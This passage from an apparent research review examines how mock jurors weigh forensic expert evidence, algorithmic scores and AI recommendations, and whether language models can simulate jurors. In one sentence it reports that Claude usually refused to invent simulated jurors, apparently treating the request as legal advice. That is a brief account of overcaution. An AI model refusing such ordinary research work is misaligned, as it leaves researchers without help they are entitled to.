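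The mock jurors learned more about how a profile is made, where scores rose by 52 points, than about how strong a match is as evidence, where scores rose by only 18. Jurors need to understand the strength of a match to weigh it, but the tutorial spent less time on that. According to the shorter account, charts and animations made little difference to average learning, although according to the full report they helped somewhat.

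Convictions depended heavily on the DNA evidence. Of the people who heard that the DNA matched, 59% voted guilty, compared with 21% of those who heard that the tests were inconclusive. Among those who heard about the match, 65% of the people who knew least after the trial voted guilty, compared with 54% of those who knew most. The least knowledgeable convicted more than 80% of the time if they had heard the tutorial without pictures, but 56% of the time if it came with the full set of pictures, which was similar to the rate for better-informed jurors.

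The Australian Institute of Criminology account presents this as evidence that understanding protects jurors from overrating DNA. That may be true, but the study can't show that the lower conviction rate was better. Every match was equally strong, so the researchers couldn't see whether better-informed jurors responded more to a strong match than to a weak one. With a one-in-a-billion match and no sign of a laboratory error, more acquittals could be a mistake. The figure of over 80% comes from only 48 people, whom the researchers grouped by their test scores afterwards rather than at random.

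People who found the tutorial easier to follow had learned slightly less from it, so a judge can't find out whether an explanation worked by asking jurors if they understood. People who thought *CSI*-type programmes were realistic also learned less. Jurors trusted the expert more when the judge called him than when the prosecution did, but better-informed jurors gave the DNA evidence the same weight in both cases.

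A shorter lesson could apply to more than one type of evidence. For *A Forensic Science Informational Video Can Help Mock Jurors* (2023), LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues made a video based on the US Justice Department's rules for forensic testimony, which forbid phrases such as "error free" and "to a scientific certainty". The video lasts four minutes, according to Criminal Legal News. Participants read a case summary and then rated five forensic expert statements that broke the rules. Those who had seen the video rated the testimony and the expert lower.

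Since all five statements were improper, the result could equally be a scepticism effect. A later experiment with 641 adults compared proper and improper testimony about a print in a mock trial. People who hadn't seen the four-minute teaching video rated the two kinds of testimony alike. Those who had seen it gave lower ratings to the improper testimony and to the expert who gave it, so the video had made them more sensitive to the difference. But it didn't change their ratings of the print itself or their verdicts, and a special instruction from the judge had no effect.

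### Notes, questions and notebooks

Jurors might also learn more if they took a more active part in the trial. The National Institute of Justice's *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2005) describes an experiment by Michael Dann, Valerie Hans and David Kaye with 480 people whom a Delaware court had called for jury duty. They watched a film about a bank robbery and deliberated in 60 juries of eight, with ten juries in each of six conditions. One set of juries got no help. The others could take notes, and some could also submit questions for a DNA expert, use a checklist that went through the evidence step by step, or consult a notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary, with one set getting all of these aids.

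The police had found two hairs in a sweatshirt near the bank, and their mitochondrial DNA matched the defendant's. People inherit this kind of DNA only from their mothers, so everyone in the same maternal line shares it, and so do some strangers. The prosecution's expert said that about six other men in the area would match, while the defence's expert said 57. The defence also pointed to the defendant's half-brother, but this was misleading because the two shared only a father and would have inherited their mitochondrial DNA from different mothers.

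The jurors coped well with much of this. Deliberation generally improved their understanding, and afterwards 90% understood that mitochondrial DNA comes only from the mother. These jurors dismissed the half-brother. But some jurors fell for the prosecutor's fallacy, accepting the prosecutor's claim that there was only a 0.02% chance that the defendant was innocent. If six other men matched and there were no other evidence, the odds would be six to one against the defendant being the source of the hairs. A quarter of jurors thought contamination was likely, though neither side had suggested it.

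The extra help made a modest difference. Juries with help didn't understand the evidence reliably better than juries with none. But across all the juries, jurors with a notebook did better than those without one, and the same was true of the checklist. Jurors who had a notebook as well as their notes, and jurors who had every kind of help, also did better than those who could only take notes. Taking notes and asking questions didn't seem to help, and only 22% of the jurors allowed to ask questions did so. Jurors who used the notebook or checklist did better than those who ignored it, but more diligent jurors would probably have done better anyway.

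These results favour aids that organise the evidence for jurors over aids that leave them to work out what they don't understand. Jurors can't ask a useful question until they know enough to notice what confuses them. But the experiment measured understanding and didn't vary the strength of the DNA evidence, so it can't show whether the notebook or the checklist made jurors more sensitive to that strength.

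### Seeing that evidence is weak and convicting anyway

Even jurors who can tell good testimony from bad may not vote accordingly. Denne, Stolzenberg and Neal (2021), in *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, had mock jurors read about a child who accused a man of sexual abuse and later withdrew the accusation. An expert for the prosecution explained that children sometimes withdraw true accusations. Depending on the version, the expert relied on published research, on a clinical theory that abused children go through predictable stages, or on personal experience and intuition. Courts in New Jersey and Kentucky have rejected testimony based on that theory.

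| | Published research | Clinical theory | Intuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (270 people): strength of the evidence, 1–7 | 4.80 | 4.08 | 3.01 |
| Experiment 1: guilty verdicts | 69.5% | 64.9% | 55.8% |
| Experiment 2 (966 people): strength of the evidence, 1–7 | 4.99 | 4.15 | 3.59 |
| Experiment 2: guilty verdicts | 65% | 63% | 57% |

In the first experiment, everyone judged three cases, one with each kind of testimony, which makes differences easier to notice. In the second, each person read only one case. In both experiments, people rated the research clearly above the theory and the theory above intuition. But while the research led to more convictions than intuition did, it did not lead to reliably more than the theory.

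This failure is less serious than it looks, because the researchers kept the content of the testimony comparable across the three versions. A juror who already believed that frightened children take back true accusations had little reason to care how the expert knew it. The conviction rate may be more troubling. In every condition, more than half of the mock jurors convicted, even though the researchers gave no other evidence to support the accusation and the expert spoke only about children in general.

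### Why the experiments disagree about sensitivity

Researchers who call jurors insensitive and those who call them sensitive have often set different tasks. Some studies compare very different pieces of evidence. Scobie describes a 1996 experiment in which mock jurors convicted more often when 20% of the population shared the attacker's enzyme type than when 80% did. That difference is easy to grasp because 80% is most people. Younan and Martire also compared experts of very different quality. Someone who can tell a very good expert from a very bad one may still not notice when an expert breaks a single rule about wording.

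Subtle flaws are also hard to find without training. In experiments by McAuliff, Kovera and others, an expert described a study of how sexualised advertisements affect men's behaviour. In some versions, the study had no control group. In others, different women had interviewed different groups of men, or the experimenter knew which men had seen the advertisements. Scobie reports that mock jurors noticed only the missing control group, but Kovera's review lists it among the flaws they missed. Both say that jurors missed the other flaws. People may do well when a lawyer or a chart points out a flaw and badly when they have to find it themselves, so the two results are consistent.

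The same people can seem insensitive to flaws in evidence before they discuss it and sensitive to them afterward. In Salerno and colleagues' experiment, students who had heard the flaws in a weak study explained still rated its author about as credible as his opponent before discussion. Most mock jury experiments end at that point, so they may underestimate what jurors can do. But discussion helped much less in groups whose members hadn't heard about the flaws.

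Whether a study measures ratings or verdicts matters as much as any of these, because a juror's belief can change a lot without changing her verdict. Suppose a juror starts out thinking there is a 50% chance the defendant is guilty, and will convict only above 90%. An expert whose evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2 would move her to 67%, and one with a ratio of 6 would move her to 86%. She gives the better expert much more weight but acquits in both cases. A study that recorded only her verdict would make her look insensitive to the difference between the experts.

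The reverse can also happen, and a study that asks only about the expert can make jurors look better at deciding cases than they are. Denne and colleagues describe an experiment by Smith and colleagues (2011) in which people distinguished weak evidence from strong when they saw it alone, but did so less well when it was part of a case. One reason may be that people interpret evidence to fit their view of the whole case. In experiments by Simon, Snow and Read (2004), reviewed by Scobie, people gave moderate ratings to separate pieces of evidence, but when the same pieces were part of a legal case, their ratings shifted to support the verdict they had chosen. A juror who has settled on guilt may therefore find a weak prosecution expert more convincing than she would have outside the case.

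## Whether jurors treat an algorithm's analysis differently from a person's

In nearly every experiment so far, the expert was a person who looked at the evidence and formed an opinion. Forensic scientists now also have programs that compare bullets, fingerprints or faces and return a score, which a witness reports to the jury. Some researchers expect jurors to defer to such a program because it seems objective, while others expect jurors to discount it because they can't see how it calculates the score.

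### Reasons to expect deference and reasons to expect distrust

People sometimes accept a machine's mistakes, which researchers call automation bias. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of drug prescribing in which errors rose by 56.9% when the software wrongly warned against a drug. It also describes RisCanvi, a program that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with the program only 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the prisoners it classes as high risk go on to reoffend. This doesn't prove blind trust, since officials may mostly be agreeing with correct low-risk ratings. But the program doesn't show them the 18% figure, so they have little reason to doubt its ratings.

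Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. *Publics' Perceptions of Machine Learning Based Risk Assessments* (Fine, 2021) reviews several explanations. A human adviser can share the blame for a bad decision. Some people think it is wrong to turn a person into a number. People also forgive human mistakes more easily. A driver soon forgets taking a wrong turn but may stop using a navigation system that makes the same mistake.

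Both predictions could be right, because trust in a machine tends to start high and fall steeply after its first error, according to research that Fine cites. A juror who has heard only that a program works might defer to it, but one who learns in cross-examination that it once matched the wrong gun might dismiss it. This is an inference from research outside the courtroom, so it needs to be tested in a trial setting.

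### From a scanned bullet to a score

In *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, the statisticians Rachel Rogers and Susan VanderPlas tested whether jurors treat an algorithm's analysis differently from a person's, using a program that compares bullets. A gun barrel has spiral grooves cut into it, and the raised strips between them, called lands, scratch the bullet as it passes. A firearms examiner compares two bullets under a microscope and judges whether the scratches match well enough to have come from the same barrel.

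The program measures the scratches instead:

1. A scanner makes a 3D image of each area of the bullet that a land has scratched.
2. The program takes a cross-section where the marks are stable and trims the edges, where the land gives way to a groove.
3. It smooths the outline twice, which leaves a profile of the scratches called a signature.
4. It measures several features of how well two signatures agree and feeds them to a random forest, a machine learning method that combines the answers of many simple decision trees. The result is a score from 0 (different guns) to 1 (same gun).

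Each bullet has several scratched areas, so the program compares every area on one bullet with every area on the other and arranges the scores in a grid. The lands come in a fixed order around the barrel, so if one gun fired both bullets, the high scores form a diagonal line across the grid. The program averages the scores on that line into a single score for the pair. Like the face-matching score of 0.92 in the discussion of statistics, this number is neither the probability that the gun fired the bullet nor a likelihood ratio.

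### The trial of Richard Cole

Rogers and VanderPlas recruited an online sample of Americans representative by age, race and gender, and analysed the answers of the 569 who passed both attention checks. Participants read testimony about an attempted robbery. The only evidence against the defendant was a comparison between a bullet from the scene and a gun from a car.

The researchers created twelve versions of the testimony by varying the examiner's conclusion, whether the testimony included the program, and whether it came with pictures. The examiner declared an identification, an elimination (the bullets came from different guns) or an inconclusive result. When the program was included, the examiner reported its score and explained what it suggested, and then someone who had helped develop the program described how it works and its limits. Courts first heard about DNA software in much the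 same way, from the company that supplied it.

| Examiner's conclusion | Score, if the program was used | Participants who convicted, with and without the program |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 0.989 | 112 of 182 (62%) |
| Inconclusive | 0.34 | 13 of 191 (7%) |
| Elimination | 0.034 | 10 of 196 (5%) |

Verdicts followed the examiner's conclusion. Adding the program made no detectable difference to how credible people found the examiner, how reliable they thought the comparison was, or how likely they thought it was that Cole was the robber. But of the 259 people who heard about the program, 65 said they understood everything about its method, compared with 99 for the examiner's own method. Rogers and VanderPlas suspect that the mathematical terms put some people off, even where the explanation wasn't technical.

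The researchers had also worried that people would read the score as a probability, taking 0.34 to mean a 34% chance that the gun was involved. They found no sign of this, since people who saw a score gave much the same range of estimates as people who didn't. This is somewhat reassuring about scores from AI tools, but the examiner had explained what each score meant, for instance that 0.34 was an inconclusive result. Jurors who get the number without an explanation might still misread it.

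### Ratings with no room to rise

High reliability ratings weaken the finding that the program made no difference. In the study, 508 of the 569 participants (89%) rated the reliability of the examiner's comparison in one of the top two of seven categories, although the question called the comparison a "subjective opinion". Rogers and VanderPlas call this scale compression and compare it to an exam with a class average of 95, which can't separate students who understand the material extremely well from those who only partly understand it. Similarly, people who already think the examiner is extremely reliable can't give a higher rating when a program agrees with him.

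The ratings could still have fallen, though, so the study is better evidence about distrust than about deference. Jurors who disliked opaque programs enough to mark down any examiner who used one could have given much lower ratings. Of the 259 people who heard from the program's developer, 250 found that witness moderately or extremely credible, so any trouble they had understanding the program didn't put most of them off the person explaining it.

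Verdicts and ratings of the strength of the evidence had more room to vary, but the results are less clear. In Rogers and VanderPlas's supplementary statistical models, people who read about the program rated the evidence against the gun as slightly stronger, but the difference just missed significance (p = 0.06). The program's effect on verdicts also just missed significance (p = 0.056), and the test doesn't show whether the program raised or lowered convictions. The experiment had 75 people read about an identification that the program supported and 107 read about one without it. With groups of that size, it could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more in the conviction rate.

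Two other differences were statistically significant in the supplement. People who heard about the program thought firearms examiners make mistakes more often, and they felt they understood the examiner's own comparison less well. Perhaps hearing about a measured comparison made the comparison by eye look less rigorous. But Rogers and VanderPlas advise against relying on the models behind these results, because they leave out the parts of the scale that few people used.

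The researchers propose to make future versions of the trial harder on the examiner, with cross-examination about error rates and wrongful convictions, so that ratings start nearer the middle. They also began a follow-up study of different ways to ask the questions, including asking for probabilities and bets.

A second problem, which better questions won't solve, is that the program and the examiner reached the same conclusion in every version. A juror who trusts the program completely and a juror who ignores it would both convict when the two report a match and acquit when they report an elimination. Researchers would need versions where the program and the examiner disagree to learn which one jurors believe, and versions where the program is wrong to learn whether jurors defer to it too much.

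### Whether impressive technology persuades

As described earlier, Koehler and colleagues found in *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness* that the examiner's experience swayed people but the sophistication of the technology didn't. This suggests that jurors don't defer to machines simply because machines look scientific, since more advanced technology should then persuade them more.

Brain scans are another test, since they look scientific and hard to dispute. In a series of experiments from 2011 that Rogers and VanderPlas review, Schweitzer and colleagues asked mock jurors to judge a defendant's state of mind at the time of the crime. Some saw brain images that added no information, and the images did not affect their judgements. *Hypothetical Courtroom*, a student study at Lynchburg, however, found that participants who read about neuroimaging evidence rated a psychopathic defendant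 as less psychopathic than those who read only a verbal description. The study provides little evidence on the question, though it does show interest in it.

Pictures of rifling, bullets and score grids didn't make the defendant, Cole, look guiltier either. In the supplement's models, people who saw the pictures rated the case against him as slightly weaker, if anything.

These results count against the idea that jurors are overly impressed by equipment, although the equipment never contradicted the witness who presented it. They also suggest that jurors may judge a program mainly by the person who vouches for it, which neither prediction covers. If so, jurors might trust a poor program presented by an experienced examiner more than a good one presented by a nervous newcomer. This remains a guess, because no experiment described here has varied both the program's accuracy and the witness's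 experience.

### A judge and an AI that disagree

In Japan, citizens sit with professional judges in serious criminal trials and help decide the verdict and the sentence. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) reports two online experiments based on this system, with 1,735 and 1,731 participants. Participants read about a murder and chose a sentence on a scale from 1 (a suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). They read that an experienced judge and an AI trained on case law had both received the full facts about the defendant, and that one recommended prison and the other a suspended sentence. Half the participants read that the judge recommended prison, and half that the AI did.

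The researchers expected people to side with the judge when the case called for sympathy, so they also varied the facts. In the first experiment, a woman strangled her husband either to escape his violence or because she was fed up with his chronic illness. In the second, a man killed his mother either because she had terminal cancer and wanted to die or because she was pressing him to leave the house.

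| Average sentence (1 = suspended, 8 = prison) | Sympathetic facts | Unsympathetic facts |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 3.43 | 5.20 |
| Second experiment | 3.64 | 5.98 |

The facts changed the sentences a great deal, but who had recommended prison made no significant difference, with or without sympathetic facts.

A result that isn't significant can still miss a real effect, so Xie (2026), in *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, reanalysed the data to see how large an effect could be ruled out, treating anything below a fifth of a standard deviation as negligible. In the first experiment, swapping the judge and the AI had an effect of 0.04 points on the eight-point scale, which counted as negligible. In the second, the effect was 0.24 points, and the data couldn't rule out an effect slightly above the limit. People in that experiment leaned slightly towards whatever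 the AI had recommended, rather than away from it.

More than half the participants in each experiment failed at least one of three simple questions about the case. The main analyses exclude them, leaving 787 and 860 people, but Xie found no significant effect in the full samples either. A bigger limitation is that everyone read two opposite recommendations, and there was no comparison group that read neither. Watamura and colleagues conclude that people deferred equally to the judge and the AI, but the result would have been the same if people had ignored both. Most people also have their own opinion about what sentence a killer deserves. They have much less to go on when an expert tells them whose gun fired a bullet, so they may rely more on advice.

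### Objecting to an algorithm and using it anyway

Watamura and colleagues report in their review that earlier research on AI in court found that people prefer humans. Chen and colleagues found that people thought a human judge's decision was fairer than a robot judge's in a consumer dispute, a bail hearing and a sentencing. Yalcin and colleagues found that people trusted a human judge more with a divorce and would rather file the case in a human judge's court. However, Dutch participants in another study rated automated decisions as more useful than those of human experts in important legal matters.

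Most of these studies asked people what they thought of being judged by a machine, not how much weight they give its output. Fine measured both. In the first of two studies, 361 people read about a man who had set fire to his ex-girlfriend's workplace, along with testimony about a risk assessment by either an expert or a machine learning program. In the second, each participant judged bail in three cases, with assessments by an expert, an automated checklist and machine learning.

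In both studies, people raised ethical concerns about the machine learning assessments and advised against using them, but their own sentences and bail decisions didn't reflect those concerns. Denne and colleagues found a similar gap between what mock jurors thought of an expert's testimony and how they voted. If the gap also holds for evidence of guilt, a juror who says during jury selection that she distrusts AI won't necessarily give AI evidence less weight at the end of the trial. However, the first study split its participants between eight versions of the case, so Fine could easily have missed a small effect on sentences. People may also have paid little attention to any risk assessment, whether it came from an algorithm or a person.

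### When the machine is wrong

The experiment by Agudo and colleagues comes closest to testing whether people defer to a mistaken machine. They asked 150 lay people in Spain to judge three defendants accused of homicide, threats and trespassing. For each case, participants read seven witness statements, which an earlier group of readers had rated as all pointing towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI then rated the defendant's probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

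Some participants saw the AI's assessment before giving their own judgement, and others saw it only afterwards. In both this experiment and a second one, the AI's wrong assessment made people's judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw it first. This supports the prediction that people defer to AI. Participants had seven statements pointing the other way, and nobody told them that the AI was infallible. Jurors are more like the participants who saw the AI's assessment first, because they hear all the evidence before they vote.

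Agudo and colleagues didn't give a comparison group the same wrong advice from a person, so their results don't show that people defer to an AI more than to a human expert. The AI had also just been right twice, whereas jurors usually see one result from a program and no record of its successes. Jurors would also often hear a defence lawyer attack the result. In a study of predictions about reoffending that Agudo and colleagues review, people made their own prediction before seeing a program's and learning that it was right 68% of the time. They changed their minds in only a minority of cases. Either predicting first or knowing the program's accuracy could explain this.

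A wrong score can also affect the jury by influencing the examiner. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) had 149 lay people act as examiners and compare a surveillance image of a robber with three faces that a facial recognition program had supposedly found. The researchers had randomly assigned the faces confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84.

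People rated the face scored 98 as most like the robber, at 4.21 out of 7, compared with 3.58 for the face scored 90 and 3.20 for the one scored 84. But the scores didn't affect whom they picked out, and each face got about a third of the identifications. More worrying for a court, 110 of the 149 people identified somebody, although the researchers had chosen all three faces as lookalikes who were presumably innocent.

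An algorithm's output can influence trained examiners too. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers shuffled the results of fingerprint database searches before giving them to examiners. Examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top of the list and more often called it a match, whether or not it was one. If an examiner has already seen the program's ranking, a jury told that "the software and the examiner agree" may count two separate opinions when the second adds little to the first. Likelihood ratios for two findings can simply be multiplied only when the findings are independent.

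*Artificial Intelligence and Jury Decision Making* (Sanford, 2025), a student conference poster, proposes giving mock jurors a trial that rests mainly on an eyewitness, facial recognition or other physical evidence. It has no results. The comparison with eyewitness testimony would be useful because a defense lawyer may want to know whether a jury would trust facial recognition software more than a witness.

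### Experts who use AI to write their opinions

A program like the bullet matcher does one task, so testers can measure its error rate. It is harder to measure an error rate for general chatbots, which experts now also use to help write their reports. In the Lynchburg study, participants' confidence in the expert fell significantly after they learned that the expert had used AI. But telling people this separately, afterwards, suggests that it should matter, and some may have lowered their ratings for that reason alone.

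Lawyers can use an expert's reliance on AI to challenge the expert's testimony, as they did in a recent civil case in Texas. Victims of a factory explosion were suing the manufacturer 3M, and their lawyers claimed that 3M's expert had used ChatGPT to create more than 80% of his report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (2026). One of his prompts read, "Show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding."

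The prompt would have damaged the expert even if he had sent it to a junior colleague, because it asked for a conclusion and left the evidence to be found afterwards. A juror who distrusted him after hearing it may have been reacting to his partisanship, his use of a chatbot, or both, and a single trial can't separate them. An experiment could separate them by showing mock jurors either the one-sided instruction or a neutral one, addressed to either ChatGPT or a research assistant. If jurors trusted the expert less only when the instruction was one-sided, they would be responding to a real flaw in the evidence. If they trusted him less for using ChatGPT even when the instruction was neutral, that would look more like algorithm aversion, though some of it might be justified doubt about whether he had checked its output.

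## Whether mock juries, human or simulated by AI, predict real ones

Nearly everything researchers know about how jurors weigh expert evidence comes from studies of people who knew they weren't on a real jury. Courts can use the results only if real jurors would react in much the same way. Some researchers have recently begun asking language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to play the jurors instead. For those results to be useful, the models also have to respond much as mock jurors do.

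### What a mock juror doesn't experience

Critics of jury simulations can point to many differences from real trials. A typical participant sits alone at a computer, reads a few pages for a small fee and votes knowing that nobody will go to prison. The firearms case that Garrett, Scurich and Crozier wrote for their mock jurors had no opening statements or closing arguments, and the examiner was the only witness. Real jurors would hear many other witnesses too, and might barely remember which phrase the examiner used for a match.

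Volunteers may also differ from people summoned by a court. *Stranger Rape or Impromptu Consensual Sex?* (2025) notes that most of the British public don't want to serve on a jury, so those who sign up for a mock one may be unusual in ways nobody has measured. Many mock jurors also never deliberate. *Mock Jurors’ Determinations of Guilt in Sexual Offences Involving Male Victims*, a 2025 review, found no study on its subject that asked jurors to discuss the case before voting.

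In one of the earliest direct tests, *Logic of Simulation in Jury Research* (Bermant, McGuire and colleagues, 1974) showed that making a simulated trial more realistic systematically changed how mock jurors responded. Even in the most realistic version, the most common verdict differed from the actual jury's. Bermant and his colleagues doubted that laboratory research was a useful basis for understanding real juries. But a single real verdict is a weak standard for judging a simulation. If ten juries had heard that trial, they might have split six to four, and nobody knows whether the actual jury would have been in the majority.

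### Why researchers simulate anyway

Defenders of mock juries reply that the alternatives are worse. The law in England and Wales largely prohibits research on real jurors, and Ross (2024), in *Mock juries, real trials*, says that legal and institutional hurdles make it almost impossible to study live criminal deliberation. Researchers have to use indirect methods, and some of the best-known research programmes have reached opposing conclusions.

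Even full access to the jury room wouldn't show what causes a verdict. If real juries acquitted more often after the defence cross-examined the forensic expert at length, the cross-examination might have persuaded them, or defence lawyers might cross-examine at length mainly when the evidence is poor. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by randomly assigning mock jurors to hear the cross-examination or not, but no court will allow that experiment in a real trial.

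Diamond (1997) judged simulations a significant improvement on informal speculation about juries, but found that researchers lacked the theory and data to say when expensive realism matters. Researchers have since tested some of the features missing from simulations, one at a time.

### Students, films and groups

Critics complain most about the use of students as mock jurors. *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations*, Bornstein's review of the first twenty years of the journal *Law and Human Behavior*, found that most simulations had used students and written trials. Studies comparing students with other participants, and written trials with other formats, had found few differences. A 2017 meta-analysis by Bornstein and colleagues found negligible differences between students and community members in both criminal and civil cases, according to *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence*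 (2025).

Students and community members can respond differently to experts even when the average difference between the two groups is near zero. McCabe and colleagues compared 138 students with 240 representative mock jurors in a simulated hearing on whether to confine a sexually violent predator. The representative jurors were more punitive and found the expert's clinical testimony more persuasive. For research on expert evidence, this is more worrying than a difference in overall conviction rates, because it suggests that a student sample could underestimate how much an expert sways a jury. The meta-analysis also doesn't resolve the objection that mock jurors' decisions have no real consequences, since that was true of the community members too.

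The medium used to present a case sometimes seems to affect how people judge it. *Intimate partner rape* (2026) cites research in which participants blamed a victim less after watching a video than after reading a written account. Koehler and colleagues similarly found that whether a method had been scientifically tested influenced online readers but not people in a realistic simulation, although their two experiments also differed in other ways.

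Many mock jury studies leave out deliberation, but this may matter less than it seems. *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence* cites a finding that at most 15% of jurors change their mind during deliberation. If that is right, most juries end up roughly where their members started, and individual votes are a useful guide to the verdict. But Salerno and colleagues found that discussion changed jurors' opinions of the experts a good deal when the jurors had heard the flaws explained, so the figure may not hold for a dispute between scientists.

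### Predicting a rate and predicting a direction

A jury simulation can be wrong about how often real juries convict and still show how a change in testimony affects convictions, because many of its faults affect all versions of a trial alike. If paid volunteers convict ten percentage points too often whatever the examiner says, the difference between their conviction rates for two versions of the testimony is still correct. Such a simulation can help a judge decide whether restricting an expert's wording would make convictions rarer, even if it is useless to a lawyer who is considering a plea deal and needs to know how likely a particular jury is to convict.

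Studies of individuals predict the size of that difference less reliably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of individuals would vote guilty after one version of the testimony and 70% after another, and that every jury of twelve adopts the view of its initial majority. Because chance gives some juries more guilty votes than others, guilty majorities form in about 67% of juries that hear the first version and 88% of those that hear the second. The ten-point gap between individuals becomes a gap of more than twenty points between juries. If the individual figures are 20% and 30%, guilty majorities form in under 1% and about 4% of juries, and the gap shrinks to less than four points. The second version produces more convictions in both cases, but a study of individuals would understate the difference between juries in the first case and overstate it in the second.

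Sometimes even the direction of an effect may not carry over to real juries. An instruction that makes people more careful when they read it on a screen could confuse them after six hours of testimony.

### How often judges agree with juries

Data from real trials can't test any one mock jury experiment, but they can show whether real verdicts follow the evidence. In the study behind *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in 8,000 civil and criminal cases how they would have decided without a jury. According to *Decisionmaking About General Damages*, the judge agreed with the jury in 79% of personal injury cases. Judges and juries disagreed no more often in difficult cases than in easy ones, which suggests that jurors understood the difficult ones.

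Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, partly repeated Kalven and Zeisel's study using criminal trials held almost fifty years later. They found that judges and juries agreed at essentially the same rate as before. Judges tended to convict more often than juries when the evidence was of middling strength. Farrell and Givelber (2010) report in *Liberation Reconsidered* that when judge and jury disagree in criminal cases, the jury is more lenient in the overwhelming majority of them. Kalven and Zeisel argued that close evidence frees jurors to act on values outside the law.

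High agreement between judges and juries is less impressive than it sounds, because some of it would occur by chance. If each convicted in 80% of cases and their verdicts were unrelated, they would still agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2). Judges and juries can also agree because they make the same mistake, such as trusting an untested bite mark method.

The results suggest that mock jury findings are most likely to apply to close cases. Researchers usually write evenly balanced cases, because an experiment can't change a verdict that is already certain. If real jurors also have the most freedom in close cases, an effect found in the laboratory should appear there, but it may be invisible in the many trials where the evidence clearly favors one side.

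### Language models in the jury box

A researcher can get thousands of answers from a language model overnight for very little money. Pompedda and colleagues used one to repeat the firearms experiment by Garrett, Scurich and Crozier. They asked OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o 5,600 times to act as a juror. The model convicted in 9.4% of its answers, whereas 50.4% of the human participants convicted.

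That comparison exaggerates the gap. A defence lawyer cross-examined the examiner in half of the model's trials, and in half, the model first received the 2016 PCAST report on the weaknesses of forensic methods. The people had neither, so the fair comparison is with the quarter of the model's answers given without cross-examination or the report. In that quarter, the model convicted about 37% of the time.

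| Examiner's conclusion | People | GPT-4o, all versions | GPT-4o, no report or cross-examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Gun "cannot be excluded" | 39% | 0.3% | under 1% |
| Markings "consistent with" the gun, class characteristics in "complete agreement" | 55% | 6% | 24% |
| Identification, "more likely than not" | 60% | 10% | 38% |
| Identification | 61% | 12% | 49% |
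| Identification, "reasonable degree of ballistic certainty" | 55% | 19% | 73% |
| Identification in the Justice Department's wording | 62% | 19% | 76% |

People convicted between 55% and 62% of the time regardless of how the examiner worded a match. Under the same conditions, the model's rate ranged from 24% to 76%, so it failed to reproduce people's indifference to the wording. Like people, it convicted more often after a match than after an inconclusive result, and its average estimates of the probability that the defendant fired the gun were within about eight percentage points of theirs. The model and people differed mostly in how high that probability had to be before they convicted.

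The PCAST report made the model far more cautious, and the model convicted only once in 2,800 answers. Pompedda and colleagues see this caution as an advantage over human jurors. Acquittal may well be right in this case, since the robber wore a mask and the police found the gun two days later. But when a model almost always acquits, its verdicts can't show whether it can tell good firearms evidence from bad. Its estimates fell even when the examiner had found the comparison inconclusive. This looks more like a scepticism effect than sensitivity to the quality of the evidence. The prompt that came with the report also described the model as "an expert juror", which may have affected its answers.

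Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Jurors*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a sexual assault case that other researchers had given to people in 2023. The models' average estimate of the probability of guilt was 64%, close to people's 59%, but they voted guilty only 21% of the time, compared with 49% for people. Like people, the models judged White defendants more harshly than Black ones and were swayed by additional accusers. They also thought guilt more likely when the accuser had reported the assault sooner, which had made little difference to people.

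### Imitating particular people

In a harder test, reported in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* (Harrington and Stillwell, 2026), about 1,200 Americans eligible for jury service read about a robbery in which one defendant had confessed and implicated another. Courts often require prosecutors to remove the second defendant's name from such confessions, because he can't cross-examine a co-defendant who doesn't testify. Each participant read one of four versions of the confession, ranging from one that named the second defendant to one that referred to "the other person", and rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely it made them to find him guilty.

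Harrington and Stillwell first asked models to invent their own jurors. Claude usually refused, apparently because it treated the request as one for legal advice. The invented jurors included a 102-year-old marine biologist and DJ, and Michael Scott, the manager in the sitcom *The Office*. So the researchers gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 the sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education of each real participant and asked what rating that person would give.

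| | Average distance from the person's rating | Average error, with direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | +0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | −2.34 |

Participants' ratings were on average 2.03 points from the group's mean, and Harrington and Stillwell conclude that all three models did worse than this human baseline. The baseline is too strict because it is the error of someone who guesses the group's average every time, so it penalises any model whose answers vary as much as people's do. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, two participants picked at random would differ by about 2.9 points on average. By that standard GPT-4.1 did fairly well, and its average rating was almost the same as the participants'.

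Claude clearly failed, with answers more than two points too low on average. Some models also did worse at imitating people with low incomes, less education or a minority background. In early tests, Harrington and Stillwell noticed that a simulated Latina nurse tended to raise discrimination and a simulated white veteran law and order, as though their views followed from their descriptions. These averages don't show whether the models ranked the four confessions as people did, which a judge choosing between the confessions would need to know.

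Companies already sell simulated jurors to trial lawyers. Schweitzer and Salerno (2025) compared commercial products' predictions in two cases with human decisions. Holland & Hart, a US law firm that quotes their conclusion on its website without naming the products, reports that the predictions differed widely from people's decisions, from other products' predictions and from the same product's earlier answers. The last problem is the most damaging for a lawyer who runs a simulation only once, but it is also the easiest to detect, because the lawyer can run the simulation again and compare the results.

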